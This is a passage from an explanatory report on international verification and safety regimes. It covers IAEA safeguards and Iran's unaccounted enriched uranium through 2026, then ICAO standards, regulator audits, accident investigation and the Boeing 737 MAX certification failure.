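In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed two sites that the government had kept secret, an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Iran could argue that it did not yet have to report Natanz, because its agreement then required design information only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. It had no such excuse for the unreported uranium imports and enrichment experiments that the IAEA later uncovered.

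Iran made concessions at first. In 2003 it accepted a stricter rule, modified Code 3.1, under which a state must report a new facility as soon as it decides to build one. It also applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily until February 2006. That month the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, which ordered it to stop enrichment and later imposed several rounds of sanctions, with Russia and China voting in favor. Iran continued to enrich uranium, and in 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed another enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow.

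In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, China, Russia and Germany. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years and to hold no more than 300 kg of it, in return for relief from sanctions. The deal also let the IAEA monitor things that ordinary safeguards do not cover, including uranium ore concentrate and the workshops that made centrifuge parts. A secret enrichment plant needs thousands of centrifuges, and it is much harder to hide that many if inspectors have counted the parts from the start.

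The negotiators also kept permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block the return of the old UN sanctions. If one of the parties complained that Iran was breaking the deal, those sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Vetoing that vote would bring the sanctions back.

The arrangement depended on all parties staying in it. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to abandon its commitments step by step. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) reports that Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and removed the extra monitoring equipment in June 2022. The IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making and says it will never be able to restore that record.

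Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and watched Iran accumulate uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The IAEA says no other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Non-Proliferation Treaty has produced highly enriched uranium. Safeguards allow this as long as the state declares the material and keeps it in peaceful use, and only the nuclear deal limited Iran to 3.67 per cent.

### The finding of June 2025 and the strikes

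On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), dealt mainly with old activities. The agency had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material and work at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and that these places had been part of a secret programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran had cleaned up sites, and the agency did not find its explanations for uranium particles credible. Inspectors could not tell whether the material from those places had been used up, mixed into declared stocks or hidden.

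The Board also found that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, but it put off reporting the matter to the Security Council. DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at Fordow. The IAEA arranged to inspect the new site, at Isfahan, on 13 June.

Israel attacked that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes ended on 24 June after damaging Fordow, both enrichment plants at Natanz and several facilities at Isfahan. The IAEA stopped its inspections and had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation.

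Iranian officials say the Board helped bring on the war. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi pointed out that the attacks came less than 24 hours after the vote and asked whether the agency was giving political cover for them, according to Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections*. A campaign of that size takes far longer than a day to prepare, so the timing does not show that the vote caused the attack. But it gives other governments a reason to worry about what could follow if they admit past violations.

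### How much uranium is unaccounted for?

Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the strikes began. Inspectors had last verified its uranium stocks on 17 May, so the IAEA worked out the figure for 13 June from later checks, Iranian information and the past output of the plants. The conversion into significant quantities, at 25 kg of uranium-235 each, is simple:

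**440.9 kg × 0.60 = 264.5 kg of uranium-235**

**264.5 ÷ 25 = about 10.6 significant quantities**

One significant quantity takes about 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. By this IAEA measure, Iran had enough for roughly ten bombs if it enriched the uranium further. That figure is a maximum because some of the material may have been below 60 per cent. To make a weapon, Iran would still have to enrich the uranium to about 90 per cent, assuming it wanted the usual weapon grade, then turn it into metal and build a working device.

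The one month allowed by the timeliness goal for this material ran out in the summer of 2025. In August Iran proposed a new arrangement under which it would consider inspections of undamaged sites case by case. It offered to report on the damaged sites within a month of concluding the arrangement, and then to negotiate further. The IAEA replied that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

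Iran and the IAEA reached a compromise in Cairo on 9 September 2025, and by November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. But Britain, France and Germany had triggered the 2015 mechanism for restoring the old UN sanctions, which returned in late September. Russia and China dispute the legality of this. In November the IAEA's Board passed another resolution urging Iran to account for its uranium, and Iran formally cancelled the Cairo agreement, as Davenport reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025).

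The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped all field inspections for a second time. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum in June, but the United States later resumed its attacks, accusing Iran of breaking the agreed terms on the Strait of Hormuz. Inspectors regained access only to the Bushehr power station, which the strikes had not damaged.

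### Fifteen months from finding to referral

The Board waited from June 2025 until September 2026 to report its finding to the Security Council. The IAEA's statute requires the report but sets no deadline. In the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany said the Board had repeatedly held back to give Iran time to cooperate. They also said Iran allowed no inspections between the Board's June and September 2026 meetings.

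On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said that the strikes had made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The association expected no action from the Council because Russia and China can veto it.

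The referral did at least lead to a debate. On 27 October the Council voted 11 to 2 to put Iran on its agenda, as Infobae's *El OIEA no detecta que Irán haya reconstruido sus instalaciones bombardeadas* (2026) reported. Russia and China objected but could not block the decision, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Director General Rafael Grossi asked Iran for information and access, and suggested returning to the Cairo agreement. The referral imposed no new sanctions, and the old ones had already returned without it.

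In its next report, dated 13 November, the IAEA said it was increasingly concerned about the enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had been due to inspect when the strikes began. The agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran told the agency that inspections could not resume until the American military threat ended.

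The Board met again the following week. The four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited Grossi's view that no technical obstacle prevented inspections of the bombed sites (Murphy, Reuters, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only Bushehr.

Iran's argument that inspectors would be in danger has some merit while the fighting continues. But it does not explain why Iran has withheld written accounts of its uranium stocks, which it could send without letting anyone into a damaged building. Iran may also fear that telling the IAEA where the uranium is would help someone bomb it.

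### Why "unverified" does not mean "diverted"

Grossi told the Security Council in October that the IAEA "has not been able to verify that there has been no diversion". This means that inspectors cannot rule diversion out. It is not an accusation, because it would be equally true if all the uranium lay under rubble.

In March 2026 the IAEA estimated that slightly more than 200 kg of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent was still at Isfahan, with more at Natanz. Iran may also have moved some of it. On the first day of the strikes, Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would take special measures to protect its nuclear material, and Grossi answered that Iran had to declare any transfer. An undeclared transfer would break the safeguards agreement, but it could be an attempt to protect the uranium from the strikes rather than a step towards making a nuclear weapon.

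Satellite images can help only a little. Grossi said in October that the agency had seen no work to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025, which makes a rapid return to large-scale enrichment at those sites less likely. But images of a ruined plant can't show what happened to containers that a few trucks could have carried away. In January 2026 a satellite photographed a new roof over a destroyed building at Natanz (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The roof might protect a clean-up or hide the removal of equipment, and inspectors would have to go inside to find out.

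Iraq shows the danger of assuming the worst. Inspectors returned in November 2002 after four years away. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later searched the country and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

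### Did inspections fail?

Critics of the IAEA can point out that inspectors visited Iraq, North Korea and Iran for years without stopping any of their programmes. North Korea now has nuclear weapons, and the IAEA does not know where Iran's most dangerous uranium is. Defenders reply that inspectors are there to raise the alarm and governments decide how to respond. The standard comprehensive agreement supports them on this point by defining the purpose of safeguards as the timely detection of diversion, and deterrence "by the risk of early detection".

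By that standard, safeguards failed in Iraq before 1991. Inspectors gave no warning of a large programme, some of it at a site they regularly visited. This was mainly because governments had given them limited powers, but that is still a weakness of the system. In North Korea, inspectors raised the alarm early, but other governments could not agree on a response that lasted.

Inspections in Iran had mixed results. Exiles and foreign intelligence services, rather than inspectors, first exposed the main secret sites. Once inspectors had access, they found much that Iran had left out of its declarations, and between 2016 and 2018 they verified that it was keeping to strict limits. They later reported every few months on the growth of Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, so governments had years of notice before the Israeli and American strikes of June 2025.

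Inspection depends on politics, because a state's consent determines what inspectors can see. The defenders' argument is too easy on the system if it treats the two as separate. After the 2015 deal broke down, the IAEA could no longer monitor most of Iran's centrifuge production. It lost track of the enriched uranium when the bombing started, because the strikes that wrecked the known enrichment plants also ended the inspections that had kept count of what those plants produced.

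These cases also give a skewed picture of how well inspections work, because the record leaves out governments that never started a secret programme because they expected to be caught. Nobody can say how many there are. The lack of cheating in most countries does not prove deterrence, since some states may never have wanted a bomb. The evidence that inspections give early warning is firmer. North Korea's samples and Iran's growing stockpile gave other governments specific facts to act on well before they faced a crisis.

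## How does civil aviation get almost every state to follow common safety rules?

Governments that neglect aviation safety find it harder to resist outside pressure than Iran or North Korea did over nuclear inspections, because their airlines need other countries' permission to fly there. Article 6 of the 1944 Chicago Convention requires this permission for scheduled airlines, and governments can make safety a condition of it. ICAO itself does not certify aircraft, pilots or airlines, and much of the pressure to comply comes from countries with valuable air-travel markets.

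### How a proposal becomes an international standard

The convention leaves the technical detail to its 19 annexes. By ICAO's count, the annexes and some related procedures contain more than 12,000 provisions. The duty to comply or report a difference applies to the provisions called standards, but not to recommended practices.

A proposal usually goes first to a group of experts, who write a draft. ICAO's Air Navigation Commission, a body of 19 specialists, reviews the draft, sends it to governments and industry for comment, and revises it, as Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard* explains. Governments nominate the commissioners, but according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* they act independently and do not represent any state. The 36-state ICAO Council makes the final decision, and adoption requires a two-thirds majority.

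The standard then takes effect unless a majority of member states disapproves, according to ICAO's *International Standards and Recommended Practices*, so a government that does nothing has accepted it. The whole process typically takes about two years. Changing the convention itself is much slower, because states have to ratify the change. In 2016 ICAO's Assembly agreed to enlarge the Council from 36 to 40 members, but the amendment did not reach the required 128 approvals until 2026, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO plans to expand its Council and Air Navigation Commission* (2026).

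Under Article 37 of the convention, states agree to make their rules as uniform as practicable. Article 38 allows a state to depart from a standard, but the state must notify ICAO immediately, or within 60 days if the Council has amended the standard and the state has not changed its rules to match. Under Article 33, states must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and crew licences if the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Sofema Aviation Services' *Article 33 of the Chicago Convention* points out that without this rule, aircraft and pilots might need fresh certification in every country they visited.

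A state can opt out of a standard without leaving the convention, but other countries may stop recognising its certificates and licences. If an aircraft or pilot falls short of an international standard, the certificate or licence must list the shortcomings. Under Article 40, that aircraft or pilot may fly only to countries that give permission.

This arrangement relies on states to report their own differences from the common rules, and many do it badly. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that just over 60 per cent of audited states had an effective system for identifying and reporting differences. About 80 per cent had trouble publishing the significant ones in the official handbook that pilots consult. ICAO blames a shortage of qualified staff and the complexity of its own rules, among other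 things. The absence of reported differences is therefore weak evidence that a state has none.

### One airliner, from Toulouse to Frankfurt

The Airbus A350-900 shows how ICAO, governments and companies divide the work. ICAO's Annex 8 contains general requirements for airworthiness. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies new designs on behalf of EU countries, has a far more detailed code. For example, it requires the structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service.

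Airbus had to prove that the aircraft met the code. Its engineers loaded the wings of a test airframe to the required level, and its pilots flew five test aircraft for more than 2,600 hours. EASA's specialists agreed with Airbus on how it would show compliance, examined the results and took part in some of the tests. A regulator cannot repeat all of a manufacturer's work, so it has to choose which parts to check closely. EASA issued a type certificate, which approves the design, on 30 September 2014.

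The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued its own type certificate six weeks later. It had been reviewing the design in parallel, and a US-EU agreement lets each side rely on much of the other's work. This is partial mutual recognition. Under full mutual recognition, one state accepts another's certificates without repeating the checks, but here the FAA still examined the points where American rules differed and made its own decision.

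Qatar Airways received the first A350 in December 2014. Because the aircraft was on Qatar's register, Qatar's regulator was responsible for its certificate of airworthiness, which covers a single aircraft. ICAO's *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2000) requires every aircraft on international flights to have this certificate, issued or accepted by the state where the aircraft is registered. Qatar also had to license the crew and certify the airline's operations.

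In January 2015 Qatar Airways began flying the A350 between Doha and Frankfurt. German officials did not need to test the wings again or examine the pilots, because Article 33 of the Chicago Convention obliged Germany to accept Qatar's certificates as long as Qatar's requirements met the international minimum. If the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) later discovers a defect in the design, it orders a repair and informs the countries where A350s are registered. Regulators in those countries must then make their airlines carry out the repair.

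Relying on the regulator in the manufacturer's country saves other regulators a lot of duplicated work, but that regulator's mistakes can affect passengers everywhere. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 made other regulators less willing to rely on the FAA's judgement.

### Auditing the regulators

Germany gains little from Article 33 if it cannot tell whether Qatar's regulator does its job. For decades ICAO did not check. Accidents increased in the late 1980s and 1990s, and growing traffic threatened to cause more. ICAO first offered voluntary, confidential assessments. In 1999 it launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme, which covers all member states, and in 2013 it moved from periodic audits to continuous monitoring, according to ICAO (2025).

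The auditors examine a government's ability to supervise aviation and do not inspect its airlines. They cover eight areas: legislation, the organisation of the regulator, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air traffic services and airports. For the audits of 2022 to 2024 they used a list of 790 questions, such as whether the law gives inspectors access to aircraft and records. A state must produce evidence for each answer. ICAO then calculates a score, known as effective implementation:

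**effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100**

A country with no aircraft manufacturers can skip the questions about manufacturing. If 700 questions apply to it and auditors find 490 answers satisfactory, its score is 70 per cent.

The global average was 69 per cent in 2025, ICAO announced in July 2026. Ten years of results for 159 states give a more detailed picture:

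| What auditors check | Average score, 2014 (%) | Average score, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| Organisation and funding of the authorities | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| Guidance and tools for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| Continuing inspection | 58.6 | 63.1 |
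| Fixing the problems found | 55.1 | 57.1 |

States have improved their rules and institutions faster than their enforcement. Scores for law, regulations, organisation, staff and guidance rose by an average of 9.6 points, while scores for licensing, inspection and fixing problems rose by only 3.7. The gap is widest in some poorer regions. In western and central Africa, the average score for aviation law was 82.6 per cent in 2024, close to the 84.5 per cent in ICAO's European and North Atlantic region. But the average score for fixing problems was 35.7 per cent in the African region, compared with 70.5 per cent in the European and North Atlantic region.

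Staffing explains part of this. According to ICAO, 45 per cent of states do not ensure that their authorities can recruit and keep enough qualified people, and airlines often pay better. About 40 per cent of states have no working procedure for graduated penalties, such as fines or suspensions, when an airline leaves a known problem unfixed.

The overall score gives every question the same weight, so a missing procedure for updating regulations counts as much as a failure to inspect airlines. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety. It also has a stronger warning, the significant safety concern, which it defines as a state allowing the holder of an authorisation to use it without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, a state might let an airline keep flying abroad when it no longer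 meets the conditions of its certificate.

At the end of 2024, nine of these significant safety concerns were open in six states: Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe has since resolved its concern, which involved air navigation services, according to ATCNews' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (August 2026).

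A published score can be years out of date. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 20 audit activities in 2025, and governments postponed another seven. At that pace, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach each of its 193 members once. The new head of the audit programme, Serkan Simitcioglu, wants to explore time limits for old results. ICAO also recorded 2,862 new findings in 2025 and closed 985.

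When ICAO does return, a state's score can change quickly. Nigeria scored 70.12 per cent in 2023, which a local trade publication called a failure. After an ICAO team visited in April 2026, the score rose to 91.45 per cent, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. Such visits verify a state's answers to earlier findings, so the 21-point rise is good evidence that Nigeria dealt with those findings, but weaker evidence that flying there became safer by a similar amount.

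### American ratings and the European blacklist

ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* lets anyone look up a state's scores, but a low score carries no automatic penalty. Other governments decide whether to act on it.

The United States began rating foreign aviation regulators in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The FAA now puts a country in Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones. American airlines must also stop selling seats on those airlines' flights under their own flight numbers, a practice called code-sharing.

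The rating applies to the whole country, so a well-run airline suffers for its government's failings. This gives the airline a strong reason to press its government for more inspectors and better laws, though it can seem unfair. The FAA has less influence over countries whose airlines have no plans to fly to the United States or share codes with American carriers.

The EU's list of banned airlines grew out of concern that travellers lacked safety information that governments had. In January 2004 a charter jet belonging to the Egyptian company Flash Airlines crashed into the Red Sea, killing all 148 people on board, most of them French. Switzerland had already banned the airline over safety problems, but French holidaymakers had not heard about it. The EU published its first common list in March 2006.

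The European Commission can ban a single airline or, if it does not trust a country's regulator, every airline certified there. Airlines can present their case first. The list of banned airlines includes some that have never flown to Europe, because it is also meant to warn Europeans who might book a domestic flight abroad. The FAA and the Commission make their own judgements, but a poor ICAO audit can lead either of them to look more closely.

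Thailand took ten years to recover fully from a bad audit. In January 2015 ICAO's auditors found that Thailand's regulator had not checked airlines properly before certifying them. By the end of March, Japan and South Korea had stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO announced a significant safety concern in June, and the FAA moved Thailand to Category 2 on 1 December. The EU reviewed Thailand that month but banned none of its airlines.

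The Thai government set up a new aviation authority, hired British advisers, and made airlines that flew abroad go through certification again. ICAO lifted its concern in October 2017. The FAA did not restore Category 1 until April 2025.

The American rating did little immediate commercial harm because Thai Airways had ended its last route to the United States in October 2015. The restrictions in Japan and South Korea, where Thai airlines were expanding, probably hurt more, so pressure from neighbouring markets can matter as much as a formal rating from Washington. Thailand rebuilt its regulator in response, but fatal accidents are too rare in any one country to show whether its passengers became safer.

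Repeat audits provide broader evidence, but the results are mixed. ICAO compared 89 audits between 2014 and 2024 with the previous audit of the same state. The score rose in 50 cases, by an average of 20.8 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15.3. The average change across all 89 was a gain of 4.9 points, which ICAO considers a positive effect of the programme. But 44 per cent of the scores fell, and some of the rises could have happened without an audit, because governments also face pressure from their own airlines, the FAA and the EU.

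### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 lost power and crashed after taking off from Ahmedabad. The crash killed 260 people, including 19 on the ground, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the state where an accident happens leads the investigation, so India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau took the lead.

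Other countries have a right to take part in the investigation. The states where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home state, can each appoint a representative. They can examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see the evidence and comment on the draft report. The US National Transportation Safety Board joined the Indian investigation because Boeing is an American company. Britain, which lost citizens in the crash, sent experts with more limited rights. If an aircraft crashes in international waters, the state of registration normally leads the investigation.

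Manufacturers can send technical advisers as part of their government's team. This creates a conflict of interest, since Boeing, for example, has a commercial reason to prefer some explanations to others. But investigators need people who know how the aircraft works, and company staff have no control over the findings. Involving several governments also makes it harder for any one of them to hide an embarrassing conclusion.

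Annex 13 calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible. India published its preliminary report in July 2025, but the investigation was still going on when ICAO released its figures for the year in July 2026.

An Annex 13 investigation is meant only to prevent accidents, and the annex expressly excludes assigning blame or legal liability. A pilot who expects a prosecutor to use his words against him has good reason to say nothing. Investigators looking for someone to blame also tend to stop too early. If they conclude only that a pilot pressed the wrong switch, they may not ask why two switches looked alike or why training did not prepare him for the mistake. Police and courts can still pursue a case, but they are supposed to do so separately.

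Many countries fall short of this ideal. Accident investigation has the lowest average score of ICAO's eight audit areas, at 56 per cent. ICAO found that only 44 per cent of states had an independent investigation authority, and on average 41 per cent had taken steps to keep safety investigations separate from judicial ones. More than half lacked adequate legal protection for records such as cockpit voice recordings, so a promise that investigators will not assign blame may do little to reassure pilots in those states.

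Investigators can recommend changes, such as a new part or a different procedure, but a regulator decides whether to require them. ICAO's *Safety Recommendations of Global Concern (SRGC)* describes a public ICAO database where states can submit recommendations about systemic problems that could recur with serious consequences, along with the responses to them. Regulators can use it to learn from crashes in other countries.

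Regulators can also learn from mistakes that did not cause a crash. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance to land, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to spread safety warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. Analysts can call the sender for details. They remove names and other identifying information before adding the report to a public database, and they alert the FAA and the industry to urgent dangers.

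The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Reporting is voluntary, so the reports cannot be used to measure how often a mistake happens. They are more useful for finding problems that nobody had noticed and explaining how they arise.

ICAO's Annex 19 now requires every state to have a voluntary reporting system as well as a compulsory one. But many states still fail to learn from near-disasters. By ICAO's count, only 38 per cent have a process to ensure that they investigate serious incidents effectively.

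### How much of the improvement is due to the rules?

Scheduled airlines had 85 accidents on about 38 million flights in 2025, or about 2.2 per million departures, according to ICAO. Four of the accidents were fatal, compared with ten in 2024, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. Two-thirds of the 2025 deaths resulted from the crash at Ahmedabad.

One year's figures are a poor guide to whether the rules are working. ICAO's accident rate rose from 1.87 per million departures in 2023 to 2.56 in 2024, then fell again. Airways reported that the International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, counted 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal. IATA uses different definitions from ICAO, so the two sets of figures should not be mixed.

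Over decades the improvement is unmistakable. Arnold Barnett of MIT and his co-author Jan Reig Torra estimated the worldwide risk of death each time a passenger boards a scheduled flight:

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

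The risk in the latest period was about one thirty-ninth of the risk in the first. Fatal accidents have also become rarer in recent years, falling from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to IATA figures in AviationPros' *IATA Safety Report Highlights Airport Infrastructure And Ground Handling Risks*.

ICAO defends its audits partly by comparing the number of fatal accidents with a projection, which applies the lowest accident rate of any year from 1975 to 1999 to the traffic of later years. Since the audits began, there have been far fewer accidents than projected. But the comparison assumes that without the audits, safety would have stopped improving in 1999. That is implausible, because Barnett and Reig Torra's figures show that the risk had already fallen by almost three-quarters between the first period they cover and 1988–1997. ICAO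 itself attributes the improvement only partly to the audits, and also credits better technology and other safety measures.

The risk fell faster after the audits started, by a factor of nearly three between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017, compared with about two in earlier decades. The audits could explain the faster fall, but the spread of better terrain-warning systems and the retirement of old aircraft during the same years could explain it equally well.

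Accident rates depend on the type of aircraft and the conditions in which it flies. IATA (2026) counted 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025 for turboprops, which are propeller aircraft with turbine engines. That is about three times the rate for all airliners. The aircraft may not be the cause, since they often serve short routes and small airports with less equipment. But they operate under the same international system as jets, so common rules alone do not produce equal safety.

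It is hard to divide the credit between rules and technology because rules often determine how fast a technology spreads. For example, an engineer at a private company developed the ground-proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm if an aircraft is about to fly into terrain, but it became standard on large American airliners because the FAA required it after the TWA crash of 1974. ICAO later adopted an international standard. The case for crediting the rules is strongest for measures like this one, where investigators identified a specific cause of death and regulators required a remedy that worked. The effect of the audits is much less certain, and the available figures are not good enough to express it as a percentage.

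## Where do the aviation rules fail or stop applying?

The Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, barely regulates air forces. Article 3 limits the treaty to civil aircraft and classifies aircraft "used in military, customs and police services" as state aircraft. The treaty does require state aircraft to get permission before entering another country's airspace. Governments must also show "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for their military pilots.

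Whether an aircraft counts as civil or state depends on how it is used, so an airliner that carries tourists one week and troops the next can change category. Under the European air traffic definition in SKYbrary's *State Aircraft* (2022), a civil-registered aircraft in military service counts as a state aircraft. Governments have not always classified aircraft the same way. ICAO's *Secretariat Study on "Civil/State Aircraft"* records a complaint about this from the international pilots' federation, which worried about crews who fly military missions in ordinary airliners.

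Excluding military aircraft made agreement much easier. In 1944 the war was still going on, and no government would have let foreigners judge its bombers. The exclusion let governments accept common rules on pilot licences and airworthiness without revealing anything about their air forces.

An earlier attempt to regulate civil and military flying together had failed. At the World Disarmament Conference, which opened in Geneva in 1932, governments discussed abolishing bombers or even all military aircraft. Air forces could convert the airliners of the time into bombers, so a ban would also have required international control of civil aviation. Governments never agreed on how that control would work. The conference had other problems, including Germany's walkout in October 1933, so its failure doesn't prove that a joint regime was impossible.

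ICAO is a poor model for restraining the military use of a technology. Nearly every state has joined it and accepted common safety rules, but those rules exempt armed forces. Limits on air forces have required separate treaties with fewer members. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, capped combat aircraft and had its own inspections, but it covered only about 30 states, and Russia left it in 2023.

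### The Boeing 737 MAX

Civil aviation's worst recent regulatory failure happened in the United States, whose regulator other countries trusted most. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

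In the original design, MCAS would act only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It needed unusual readings of both the wing's angle to the oncoming air and the g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests in 2016 showed that the aircraft also needed help at low speed, so Boeing's engineers removed the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about half the stabiliser's full nose-down travel. A single faulty sensor could now trigger MCAS, and MCAS could act again after the pilots had countered it.

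American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check compliance on its behalf, so it does not have to hire many more engineers. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to be taught did not know that Boeing had changed MCAS to work at low speed as well, and they agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

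Delegating checks to Boeing was only part of the problem. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. A regulator that does more of the checks itself can still make mistakes if its description of the design is outdated. Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise an MCAS malfunction and respond within a few seconds.

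On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators later listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, a badly calibrated sensor and poor maintenance. After the crash, the FAA reminded pilots how to stop an unwanted movement of the stabiliser. In December its analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

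Most other regulators acted on the MAX before the FAA did, though they would normally have waited for the FAA, which had certified the design. On 12 March, when much of the world was already closed to the MAX, the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the plane.

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to fly again |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
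| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

The European regulator, EASA, accepted much of the FAA's work on the MAX in 2017, but in April 2019 it told the FAA that it would approve the design changes itself. It examined the flight controls more widely and had its own pilots fly the aircraft. The corrected MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the control column. EASA and Canada also let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA did not. China's trade dispute with the United States may have contributed to its longer delay in approving the aircraft.

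### Reforms that are still incomplete

Congress tightened the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts on its behalf. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. Before delegating work on a critical design feature, the FAA must review the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.

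Congress also barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting crews to faults. Boeing had not finished two further versions, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, by then, and Congress exempted them. In return, it required other safety improvements, which Boeing's customers must eventually fit to older MAX aircraft too.

The new law did not prevent a failure in the factory. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts, though nobody died. The FAA capped MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. In September 2025, after years in which the FAA had issued all of the MAX airworthiness certificates itself, it let Boeing resume issuing certificates for some new aircraft in alternate weeks. In October it raised the monthly production limit to 42.

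Another rule, adopted in 2024, requires aircraft manufacturers to run a formal system for finding and reducing safety risks. Existing manufacturers have until May 2027 to comply, so in 2026 it is too early to judge the results. The FAA still delegates work to manufacturers.

### Weapons and threats against airliners

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Alaska to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. The Chicago Convention exempted military aircraft, which left an obvious gap, because a fighter pilot could do far more harm to an airliner than an improperly licensed civil pilot could.

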